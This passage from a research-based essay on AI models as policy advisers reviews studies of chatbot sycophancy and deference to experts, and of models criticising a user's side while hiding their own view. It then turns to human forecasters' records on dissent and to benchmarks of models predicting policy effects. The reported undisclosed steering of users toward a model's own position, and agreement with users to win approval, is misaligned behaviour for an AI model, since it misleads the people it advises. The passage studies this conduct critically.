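Pradhan and colleagues also checked whether models disclose their own positions. Across the study's five subjects, which ranged from moral dilemmas to software, 85% of the hypothetical replies that criticised the user's side one-sidedly did not state a view as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of such replies, GPT-5.6 Terra in 9%, Grok in 1% and Muse in none. Models also criticised the user's side one-sidedly more often when it conflicted with their own position (46% of replies) than when the two agreed (16%).

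One example is whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Claude Sonnet 5 picks "acceptable" when forced to choose. It told a user who leaned the other way that it would test their view rather than just confirm it, and said much the same to a user who already agreed. Both replies then moved towards "acceptable", with scores of +2.0 and +1.5, but the model didn't tell either user that it would have picked that side anyway.

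The 85% also includes replies that few people would call covert. Grok's reply "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" counts as undisclosed because Grok did not present it as its own opinion, but the position is obvious. The overall figure also overstates the risk for policy questions. Models pushed their positions more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy, where the more common problem was agreeing with the user.

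Pradhan and colleagues tested whether a model that follows the user still has a position of its own at that moment, using the three models whose weights are public. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers, predicted whether the position in the prompt was the one the model picks when forced to choose. Ministral followed users more closely than any other model on policy, but the probe's predictions for it were still 88% accurate, against a baseline of 53%.

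A model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its reply, so the researchers also pushed the activations in the direction that the probe work had linked to disagreement with the model's own side. They did this while the model read the prompt and wrote its answer. Qwen's average score in the hypothetical setting went from +1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's barely moved. A random push of the same size had little effect. The targeted push also changed almost nothing when the user had asked for an argument for one side, so the signal seems to influence a model's advice but not its advocacy.

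This is good evidence that the signal can change advice in two models, but weaker evidence that it normally does. Removing the signal left the replies unchanged, which Pradhan and colleagues attribute to the model storing the same information in several places. The full push also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, although a push half as strong left 96% of replies intact and shifted them in the same direction. The researchers could not run these tests on GPT, Grok or Claude, which many more people use for advice.

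### Approval and deference

A developer could test whether some part of training causes one of these behaviours by training the same model twice, once with that part and once without. None of the studies in this section did this, so the evidence about causes is indirect, and it is stronger for some causes than for others.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a preference among raters for balanced answers could explain much of how chatbots respond to policy questions. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured that preference on 20 divisive issues in the United States, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took almost all the questions from Reddit posts and collected the default answers of five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write answers for each side and a balanced answer that gave each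 side a short paragraph. Then 7,434 people stated their positions and rated answers without knowing which model had written them. Approval runs from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from the more liberal side | Approval from the more conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
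| Claude Opus 4.6 default | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 default | 0.61 | 0.60 |

People preferred answers that took their side, but not by much. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as the one with the highest approval that both sides can share equally, and the balanced answer came closest to this on 60% of the issues. The gap varied by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. On moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

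These figures suggest how training on approval could produce two of the behaviours that Pradhan and colleagues found. If half the users are on each side and the model can't tell which, a balanced answer scores about 0.685 on average and a one-sided answer about 0.61. If the model instead has probability *p* of guessing the user's side correctly, siding with the user scores about 0.745*p* + 0.475(1 − *p*), which exceeds the balanced answer's score once *p* is above 78%. A user who mentions leaning towards one side gives the model nearly that much certainty. The same reward could therefore teach a model to give balanced answers until a user reveals an opinion, and then to agree with it.

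That would fit GPT, Qwen and Ministral, but not Grok, which often opposed the user, or Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse, which gave no verdict even after the user had said which way they leaned. The default answers in the table also don't look like simple attempts to win approval from both sides. Stray and colleagues have shown what people approve of, but it remains an inference that this approval explains the models' behaviour. They also chose issues that depend mainly on values, so their results don't show that people would, or should, prefer two equal paragraphs on an empirical question such as whether an allowance raises rents.

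There is more direct evidence that models tend to defer to experts. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four older or smaller models yes-or-no questions and added a line claiming that a group had already answered them. They made up the group and varied only its size, its answer and whether it consisted of experts, friends or other language models. The group's answer was wrong about half the time.

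| Task | Followed nine experts who were wrong | Followed nine language models that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. The models got only 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong when they weren't shown any group's answer, so the word "experts" caused many errors. In another test, one expert and one language model gave opposite answers. The models seldom changed their answers, but when they did on reading questions, they switched to the expert's answer 91% of the time.

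Because only the label differed, this experiment does show a cause, but only for claims about experts in the prompt, on questions that have little to do with policy. It is less certain whether models also give extra weight to the experts they read during training. Gürdal and Torul found slight evidence that they do. On the same proposition, 13 of their 15 models agreed with Nobel laureates more often than with other economists, by 0.7 to 3 percentage points. But prominent economists write more of the text that models learn from, so the models might favour them without recognising them as authorities.

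### Written rules, tests and government buyers

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution*, which warns that its models may not always behave as intended. Anthropic wants Claude to seem fair to people across the political spectrum and to "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions", according to learntechmaury's *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from the 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and one about presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* interprets the Spec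 to mean that a model discussing taxation should give the pros and cons without a built-in stance.

Claude Sonnet 5's tendency to give no verdict is consistent with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's rules sound similar, but GPT-5.6 Terra gave no verdict in only 5% of its policy replies and mostly sided with the user. If both companies trained their models to follow their rules, the wording of the rules can't explain most of the difference. The companies may interpret "balanced" and "objective" differently, or other parts of training may outweigh the rules. The rules could also have changed by the time OpenAI trained GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer publish a blog post for every update.

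Tests may influence models more than principles do, because a developer can train a model to score well on them. Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025, saying it wanted Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement (Fortune, 2025). The test sends a model matched requests from opposite political sides, and a second model judges whether the first helped both equally.

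Amayuelas and colleagues applied a procedure of this kind to 12,318 pairs of passages from their 11 models. The judge rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, and all 11 models favoured the same side. The overall rate depends on the judge, and the most lenient of three rated fewer than 3% of the pairs uneven. With all three judges, the uneven pairs were concentrated in the same topics.

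Even-handedness tests that ask for matched arguments resemble the advocacy request in Pradhan and colleagues' study, which every model handled almost perfectly. A model can therefore do well on these tests and still, when asked for advice, agree with every user or press its own view on them. The tests might help explain why the models are so alike when they argue a case on request, but not why they differ so much when they give advice, because the tests don't measure advice. They also don't check whether the arguments are true.

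Governments can also use their purchasing to push developers towards neutrality. In July 2025 a White House order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. Fortune reports that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

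The timing makes some influence likely but doesn't show how much. OpenAI published its rule about an objective point of view in early 2025, before the order. Qwen comes from a Chinese company with little reason to design its models for American agencies, yet it argues either side of a question as readily as the American models do. Government pressure may have done more to make companies measure and advertise neutrality than to change their models' answers. Comparing one company's models from before and after the order would give better evidence, although other parts of training usually change between versions too.

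The order's two conditions can also conflict. On a question about a policy's effects, such as whether a housing allowance raises rents, an answer with one paragraph for each side might win more approval and do better on a test of equal treatment. But if the evidence mostly points one way, that answer would make a minister think the evidence is evenly divided.

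## How often lone dissenters turn out to be right

An adviser who reasons from one principle and accepts its conclusions will sometimes contradict most experts. Defenders of such advisers like to cite Friedman, whose speech people remember because he was right about the Phillips curve when the big forecasting models were wrong. Judging dissenters in general requires also counting the ones who were wrong, and two research projects have done this for forecasters.

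### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from roughly 280 experts over about 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts took part on condition of anonymity and answered questions about dozens of countries, both inside and outside their fields. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a question typically offered three outcomes, such as a governing party gaining strength, losing it or staying about the same, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10.

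Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the number of predictions in the study at about 28,000 in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The podcast Freakonomics, where Tetlock discussed the study, gives about 80,000, probably because it counts the three ratings in each answer separately.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Education, experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and neither did being on the left or the right. Style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed two names from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. *Hedgehogs* apply one big idea to many subjects, while *foxes* draw on many ideas and doubt themselves more. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a reader's account of the book, gives these scores:

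| Forecaster | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Best statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each country's trend | 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Always stating how often each outcome occurred over the whole period | 0 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

These scores look like the Brier score's resolution minus its reliability, because always forecasting the overall frequency scored 0, and that strategy has zero resolution and zero reliability. If so, the hedgehogs' Brier scores were about 0.04 worse than the foxes' would have been on the same questions. Neither group scored nearly as well as the statistical models.

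Foxes predicted better in their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs predicted worse in theirs. In WNYC's *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock attributes this to hedgehogs using their knowledge selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions.

Hedgehogs also said 0% or 100% more often than foxes, which is risky under the Brier score. A forecaster who says 100% instead of 80% improves by 0.04 if the event happens and loses 0.36 if it doesn't, so the bolder forecast helps only if such events happen more than 90% of the time. Hedgehogs objected that anyone who makes bold forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and that a scorer should give extra credit for the bold forecasts that come true. Tetlock tried this, but LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of his book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that no reasonable amount of extra credit made up for the hedgehogs' misses. *Philip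 Tetlock's Long Now Talk* notes that foxes made fewer extreme forecasts but were better calibrated when they did.

The most worrying result for anyone who wants a committed adviser is that hedgehogs learned little from their failed forecasts. Tetlock worked out how far each expert should have changed their mind after an outcome, given what they had said beforehand. Hedgehogs moved 80% of the required distance when their forecasts were right but only 19% when they were wrong. Foxes moved about the same share in both cases, 60% and 59%. If a failed forecast should have lowered someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. Hedgehogs would therefore grow more confident over a run of equally informative hits and misses.

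But foxes' openness to different possibilities seems to have hurt their accuracy when Tetlock asked experts to imagine several ways that events might unfold. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theory, while foxes took them all seriously and gave them probabilities that added up to well over 100%. An adviser who keeps several causal models could make the same mistake, because writing out a scenario in detail makes it feel more likely. Each time the adviser adds a model, they have to lower the probabilities of the others.

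### Do hedgehogs do better on policy?

John Cochrane, replying to Tetlock and Gardner in Cato Unbound, argued that Tetlock's study tested hedgehogs on the wrong questions. Tetlock mostly asked what would happen, such as whether inflation would rise. Economists spend most of their time on what would happen *if* a government did something, and Cochrane thinks a few firm principles help with this. He points out that Friedman was a hedgehog and got the big picture right in 1968 while the foxes around him missed it.

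This objection is serious because policy advice consists mainly of such conditional forecasts. Tetlock and Gardner accepted that it deserved a test but doubted that hedgehogs would pass. They also explained that the test is hard to run because a government rarely enacts exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind. A forecaster who turns out wrong can therefore say the condition was never met. The economist Robin Hanson suggested scoring only the forecasts whose conditions came true, which would take many more forecasts than Tetlock collected.

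Cochrane also concedes that principles are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. For the Phillips curve, the size of the shift was what mattered. Tetlock's study is thus good evidence against trusting hedgehogs to forecast next year's events, but weaker evidence about whether to trust them on the effects of a tax.

### Why a correct extreme call can be a bad sign

Tetlock sorted people by how they think, not by whether they disagreed with the majority. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) studied forecasters who departed from the majority and were right. Their paper, *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and *Wall Street Journal* forecasts to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgement.

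NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains a model in which forecasters have to interpret unreliable signals. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the information will usually discount a signal that points to one. The people who make extreme predictions are therefore mostly those who overreact to signals.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, inflation surges in 5 years out of 100. A warning sign appears in 60% of those years, but also in 20% of ordinary years, so it appears in 3 surge years and 19 ordinary ones. Even when the sign appears, a surge is only about 14% likely, so a careful forecaster never predicts one and is wrong in 5 years. Another forecaster predicts a surge whenever the sign appears. This forecaster is wrong in 21 years, and so is less accurate overall, but correctly predicts 3 of the 5 surges, while the careful one predicts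 none.

Some forecasters may know more than the others. Suppose that in a group of 100, 88 are careful, 10 overreact, and 2 have excellent information and predict 90% of surges, with false alarms in only 1% of ordinary years. On average, 6 of those who overreact and 1.8 of the well informed will have predicted any given surge. A forecaster who predicted it therefore has a 77% chance of being an overreactor and a 23% chance of being well informed. A second correct prediction changes these figures only to 69% and 31%. False alarms distinguish the two groups much better. Over 20 ordinary years, an overreactor will raise about four, and a well-informed forecaster will probably raise none.

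Survey data from the *Wall Street Journal* fit this account. Every six months the newspaper asked about 50 economists to forecast figures such as inflation and interest rates, and Denrell and Fang analysed seven of these surveys. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who made the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

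Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was among the few who correctly predicted high inflation when most expected it to be low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

These data cover only about three years, and the 41.5% describes one person. Part of the result follows from arithmetic, because if the average is usually close to the truth, forecasts far from the average will usually be wrong by a lot. Denrell's claim that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all" is stronger than the model supports. In the example above, one correct call raised the chance that a forecaster was well informed from 2% to 23%, although the chance that they overreact rose even more.

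Incentives may matter as well as judgement. Denrell chose the newspaper's survey because he thought its forecasters had no reason to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce studied interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the same newspaper's panel. They found evidence consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. Independent forecasters have more to gain from publicity. On Freakonomics, the economist Steven Levitt described a mother who predicts a stock market crash every year, has been right twice in 15 years, and talks a lot about those two predictions.

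### Dissenters with more than one prediction

Well-known dissents in economics and medicine show that the same person, or the same kind of argument, can be right once and wrong the next time.

Friedman's 1968 argument about the Phillips curve held up well, but his warnings of renewed inflation in the 1980s proved wrong. The narrow measure of the American money supply that he watched grew by more than 10% in the year to mid-1983, and he expected high inflation to return by about the middle of the decade. Inflation instead stayed around 4% in 1984 and 1985 and fell below 2% in 1986. His forecast relied on a stable link between money and spending, which broke down. Banks had begun to pay interest on current accounts and inflation was already lower, so people were willing to hold more money without spending it.

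Cochrane could answer that hedgehogs should avoid this kind of forecast. He praises Friedman for not issuing quarterly inflation forecasts. The 1968 argument was about what would happen if a government held unemployment down, whereas the later warnings were forecasts of inflation itself.

That defence works less well for Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In February 2021 he warned that the Biden administration's planned stimulus could set off inflation of a kind not seen in a generation. He reasoned that the stimulus would add about 150 billion dollars a month to an economy that was producing perhaps 50 billion a month less than it could. Most forecasters expected inflation to stay near 2%, but it reached 9.1% in June 2022.

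In March 2021 Summers put the chance of a serious acceleration in inflation at only about one third. That forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.44, but a forecast of 5% would have scored an even worse 0.90. Summers may also have been right partly for the wrong reason. In 2023 Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early rise in inflation to energy and food prices and to shortages, and found that the overheated labour market became more important later.

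In June 2022 Summers said that bringing inflation down would take five years of unemployment at 6%, two years at 7.5%, or one year at 10%. Following the arithmetic of the Phillips curve, each option adds up to five percentage points of unemployment above a 5% baseline, summed over the years. A year later inflation was about 3%, and unemployment had never reached 4%. This time his forecast was conditional, about what a policy would need to do, and it was much too pessimistic. If shortages had caused much of the inflation, it could fall as they eased, without mass unemployment.

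Two open letters make a similar pair, one right and one wrong. In the correct one, published in July 2020 with the backing of 239 scientists, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton called for COVID-19 to be treated as airborne. The World Health Organization had told the public in March that it was not. The scientists argued from physics and past outbreaks that people breathe out particles small enough to float across a room, so keeping a metre or two apart would not be enough indoors and buildings needed better ventilation. By the end of 2021 the WHO had accepted airborne transmission.

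In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and commentators published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. They warned that the Fed's plan to buy $600 billion of government bonds risked "currency debasement and inflation". Their mechanism was plausible, since the Fed would pay for the bonds with new money, but banks mostly held on to that money. Consumer prices rose by about 3% in 2011 and by an average of less than 1.5% a year over the next five years. When Bloomberg contacted the signatories in 2014, those who answered stood by the letter, and some said that the inflation could still come. Tetlock's hedgehogs often defended failed forecasts in the same way, by saying they were right but early.

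The 239 scientists disagreed with public health officials, but perhaps not with the leading experts on airborne particles. An adviser who had polled aerosol scientists in mid-2020 might have reported the 239's view as the consensus. Some apparent victories for dissenters may be cases where officials consulted the wrong profession.

### The 364 economists

Britain's most famous letter from economists expressed the majority view. In March 1981, with unemployment near 10%, Margaret Thatcher's government raised taxes to cut its borrowing. Two Cambridge economists, Frank Hahn and Robert Neild, drafted a protest that 364 university economists signed. It said that neither theory nor evidence supported the government's belief that the economy would recover by itself, and that present policies would "deepen the depression". *Did the 1981 Budget refute naïve Keynesianism?* says that the overwhelming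 majority of British academic economists disapproved of the budget. The dissenters were the monetarists who supported it, reasoning mainly from one principle, that controlling the money supply controls inflation.

The usual verdict is that the dissenters were right. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Can 364 economists all be wrong?* says the economy began to grow almost immediately and inflation fell. Geoffrey Wood argues in *364 Economists on Economic Policy* that theory and the evidence of the time supported the government. Wood later applied much the same principle to another central bank, with less success, when he signed the 2010 letter to Bernanke.

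Nickell (2006), one of the 364, disputes the usual verdict in *The Budget of 1981 Was Over the Top*. He points out that a depression deepens whenever output grows more slowly than the economy's capacity, even if output is rising. By one measure, unemployment climbed until 1983, peaking at 12.5%, and stayed at 11% or more until 1987. By another, it climbed until 1986. Nickell concludes that the 364 were right, but admits that as a signatory he has a stake in that conclusion.

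Neild is less sure in *The 1981 statement by 364 economists*, written when he was 87. He concedes that the depression deepened less than he and Hahn had predicted. He also came to think that Britain had needed a short, hard squeeze to stop inflation, which most economists, including himself, had been unwilling to recommend. But he notes that the other side's forecast failed too. In 1980 Friedman had promised that any rise in unemployment would be temporary and that "a much sharper reduction" would follow, but unemployment stayed above 10% for six years.

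The dispute has lasted because the letter gave no numbers. "Deepen the depression" is false if it means that output would fall and true if it means unemployment would rise. The fall in inflation doesn't settle the dispute either, because Nickell's own model, in which inflation subsides when unemployment is high enough, also predicted it. If the 364 had predicted that unemployment would still be above 10% in 1985, and the monetarists had predicted that it wouldn't, the monetarists would have been wrong.

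### A 2% chance of being right

Nobody can use cases like these to work out how often dissenters are right, because people remember the ones that turned out to matter. But a simple calculation shows how misleading such cases can be.

Suppose most experts agree on each of 100 policy questions and are wrong on 10 of them. On each question, five dissenters propose models that contradict the consensus and one another, and whenever the consensus is wrong, one of the five models is right. Ten of the 500 dissents are then correct, so a dissenter picked at random is right 2% of the time (10% × 1/5).

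A historian who starts with the experts' ten mistakes will find a correct dissenter every time, probably one who was mocked or ignored. But nearly all the other 490 dissenters will have been ignored too, so being ignored is almost no evidence that a dissenter is right.

The 2% would fall to 1% if nobody had the right answer in half the cases where the experts were wrong. It rises when a question has fewer possible answers. For example, a virus either spreads substantially through the air or it doesn't, so anyone who disagrees with a mistaken consensus on this point is right. If the experts are wrong 10% of the time, a dissenter on such a question has a 10% chance of being right.

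Either chance can justify spending money to find out more. Suppose adopting the dissenter's policy would gain 100 million euros if the dissenter is right and lose 10 million if not. The government can first run a test that a correct dissenter passes 90% of the time and a mistaken one 10% of the time.

| Chance that the dissenter is right | Average result of adopting the policy at once | Chance after passing the test | Most the test is worth |
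|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −€7.8 million | 16% | €0.8 million |
| 10% | +€1 million | 50% | €7.1 million |

In the first row, the government should reject the policy if it can't test it, because a 2% chance of gaining 100 million euros is worth less than a 98% chance of losing 10 million. But it should pay up to about 800,000 euros for the test, because the dissenter will pass 11.6% of the time, and adopting the policy after a pass is worth about 7 million on average, even though the dissenter is still probably wrong. In the second row, the policy is just barely worth adopting without a test.

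This works only when the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. If the policy would gain only 20 million, a dissenter who started with a 2% chance of being right would not be worth following even after passing the test, so the test would have no value. It must also be possible for the dissenter to fail, which in a reversible pilot requires someone to decide beforehand what result would count as failure. In 2020 the balance of gain and loss favoured the scientists, at least for the simplest measures. Opening windows had little downside, so officials could have recommended it before settling how the virus spread.

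A government can't do this for every dissenter, though. If it tests all five rivals on each of the 100 questions, at 800,000 euros a test, it will spend 400 million euros and roughly break even. It needs a way to tell which of the 500 dissenters deserve a test.

### Telling the better dissenters apart

There is little evidence that a stated mechanism marks the better dissenters, although it is the first thing many people look for. Friedman gave one in both 1968 and 1983, and the 2010 letter and the appeal about COVID-19 each included one. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with a single mechanism, did worse than foxes. LeCompte infers that experts who construct intricate scenarios are likely to convince people whether or not they are accurate. A mechanism still helps others find out what went wrong, as it did after Finland's housing reform.

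Risky predictions, which would probably fail if the dissenter were wrong, are more useful. In the calculation above, passing one test raised a dissenter's chance of being right from 2% to 16%, and passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to 62%. Friedman's 1968 claim was risky, but the monetarists' 1981 prediction that inflation would fall was not, because their opponents' model also implied it.

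But risky predictions identify the better dissenters only if someone also counts the failed ones. Cochrane (2014) quotes the example of Elaine Garzarelli, who correctly predicted the stock market crash of 1987 but was "absolutely bullish" in October 2007, just before a much longer collapse. Denrell and Fang's results are a reason not to judge anyone by their correct predictions alone.

A scored record of all a person's forecasts has the best evidence behind it. In Tetlock's study, people who did well on short-term questions also did well on long-term ones and on questions outside their field. In a later tournament funded by a US intelligence agency, Tetlock's team named the top 2% of its forecasters each year "superforecasters". Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of them kept that rank the following year, far more than luck would explain.

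A forecasting tournament record is limited evidence of whether to trust someone's dissents. Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen within months, not what a policy would cause. A forecaster can also earn an excellent score by almost always agreeing with a good consensus, and that score is little evidence of how reliable their rare dissents are. The most relevant record would cover only a person's dissents, showing how often they departed from the majority, what probability they stated, and how often they were right. None of Tetlock's or Denrell and Fang's published results scores dissents about policy effects in this way, and few people dissent often enough to build such a record. An AI adviser could build one much faster by answering thousands of past questions, provided it had not already seen the outcomes.

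A client who has no such record can still ask how a dissenter responded to their last failed forecast. After a miss, hedgehogs revised their beliefs less than a fifth as much as they should have, and foxes more than half as much. A dissenter who can name a failed forecast and explain how it changed their model is at least behaving like the foxes.

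## How well AI models predict the effects of policies

An AI model can answer thousands of questions about past policies in a day, and researchers have begun to score the answers. Some have tested whether models can identify the direction of effects that economists have already measured. The economist Eva Vivalt asked models to predict the size of effects that nobody had yet published. The models did better on Vivalt's test, although it sounds harder.

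### The direction of an effect

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun et al., 2025) collects 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a short description of the setting and the sign of the effect, which is positive, negative, mixed or none (no statistically significant effect). Language models extracted the findings. Three economics professors checked 206 of them and rated nearly all the signs correct or mostly correct.

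A model might be given a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour during a regional recession and asked to predict the sign of the effect on employment. A 2026 revision of the study gives results for 19 models on 1,807 findings. The newest models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best models got about 84% right, and the average was 69% in economics and slightly lower in finance. A statistical model that used only the words in the question got about 47%, so the language models were using more than vocabulary.

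The models did badly when a policy had no clear effect. In economics they identified 80% of the positive effects and 66% of the negative ones, but only 18% of the cases in which the study found no significant effect. The Finnish housing reform, where each extra euro of allowance added about one cent to rents, would probably be in that last group, and a typical model would have predicted an effect. The low score is partly a result of how the test works, because a small study can miss a real effect and a model can't predict that from a description of the economy.

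Lee and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o, an older model, would answer "Unknown" when it lacked information. They removed the description of the setting and allowed that answer, but GPT-4o gave it for only 7% of the economics questions and 9% of the finance questions.

### When the setting reverses the sign

In another task, models saw one study's finding and predicted the result of a related study in a different setting. For example, given that higher subsidies led more people to take up insurance in a field experiment in China's Jiangxi province, models had to predict what higher subsidies did on a subsidised American insurance exchange. The two findings had the same sign in 291 of the 415 pairs, so an adviser who always copied the first study's sign would be right 70.1% of the time. The average model was right about 75% of the time.

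| Model | One economics finding | Related study, all pairs | Related study, signs differ | Related study, first sign falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 90.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 79.3% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 76.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 64.6% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Average of 19 models | 69.0% | 74.8% | 44.3% | 58.7% |

When the two studies' signs differed, the average model was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 55.8% when it didn't see the first study, and it repeated the first study's sign 44.1% of the time. When the signs matched, seeing the first study raised accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The models relied on relevant precedents, including ones that didn't apply. Extra text alone doesn't explain these results, because an unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about four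 points in both groups.

These figures show how often a forecaster was right when it departed from precedent, a record that is missing for human dissenters. The average model predicted a different sign from the first study's in about 105 of the 415 pairs and was right in about 55 of them, or 52%. When it followed the first study, it was right 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores imply that at least 72% of its departures were right. But a single earlier study has much less authority than an expert consensus, so a model that dissents from a consensus could easily be right less often.

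Three economists who answered ten questions on each task also found the reversals hard. They got 47.2% of them right, compared with 36.3% for the commercial models on the same questions. When the researchers secretly falsified the first study's sign, the economists got 23.3% right and the commercial models got 50.3%. The samples are tiny, but they give no reason to think that economists would handle a misleading precedent much better than the models.

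Some of the reversals may come from poor matching rather than the setting. Economists agreed with the automatic matching on eight of ten pairs, and only 17 of the 415 pairs passed its strictest version. Among the 170 pairs that passed a moderately strict version, the models still did much worse when the signs differed.

### Findings that defy intuition

Causal reasoning is most useful when the right answer is surprising. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested models on 40 prominent policy studies, grouped by whether an informed layperson would have expected the result. In one of the counter-intuitive cases, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents treated the fine as a price for lateness and no longer felt morally obliged to be on time. In another, violent crime fell when violent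 films came out, because potential offenders were in the cinema.

GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered questions on 40 cases, ten times with each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers in all. Fourteen cases asked a yes-or-no question. The models got 98.7% of these right, but the correct answer was always "no", so the score is weak evidence that they can predict policy effects. In the other 26 cases, the models chose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". Of these cases, 13 were classed as obvious, 5 as ambiguous and 8 as counter-intuitive.

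| Prompt | All 26 directional cases | The 8 counter-intuitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Tells the model that it is an experienced econometrician | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Asks it to think step by step about causes and confounders | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Gives it a template for mechanisms, confounders and a prediction | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Mentions that some analysts see no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

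Across all the prompts, the models got 68.2% of the obvious cases right and 69.0% of the counter-intuitive ones, so the counter-intuitive cases were no harder on average. But thinking step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious cases and by only 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones. The published averages imply that step-by-step answers were right at least 96% of the time on the obvious cases, compared with 84% on the counter-intuitive ones.

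He's explanation is that the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and only partly overcomes it. The errors were stable, since taking the majority of a model's ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69.0% to 71.9%.

The wording of the questions may explain some of the errors. He asked what would have happened to an outcome if the policy had *not* been introduced. For the daycare fines, the correct answer is "decrease", because fewer parents would have been late without them. Recalling the study but missing the "not" leads to the answer "increase", and so does assuming that fines make parents punctual. "No significant change" is also a natural answer, since the centres would have carried on as before without the fines. This confusion would help explain why the models got nearly a third of the obvious cases wrong, and why working through the question helped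 so much.

The conclusion about surprising results also depends on only eight cases. The p-value of less than 0.001 for the gap in He's regression probably overstates the certainty, because the regression allows some cases to be harder than others but assumes that step-by-step thinking helps every case in a group equally. Answers to the same case had a correlation of about 0.67, so by the formula for effective votes, the 1,600 answers to those eight cases were equivalent to roughly 12 independent ones.

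Accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% right, about the same as its score on all 26 directional cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 73.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 got 64.8%, and GPT-4.1 got 43.2%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine got between 63% and 65% of all 40 cases right, while GPT-5.2 got 96.3%. Some models missed surprising causal effects in May 2026, but the best one got most of them right, at least on famous examples, so the study doesn't show that language models in general miss such effects.

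The effect of the prompts is more worrying for policy advice. Mentioning that some analysts saw no effect cut accuracy by more than half, much as the invented experts misled models in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment. Telling a model to act as an econometrician also lowered its accuracy, and 65% of its errors in that role were answers of "no significant change". He attributes this to excessive hedging. Gürdal and Torul asked their 15 models to answer as expert economists, which may have affected their results too.

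### The size of an effect

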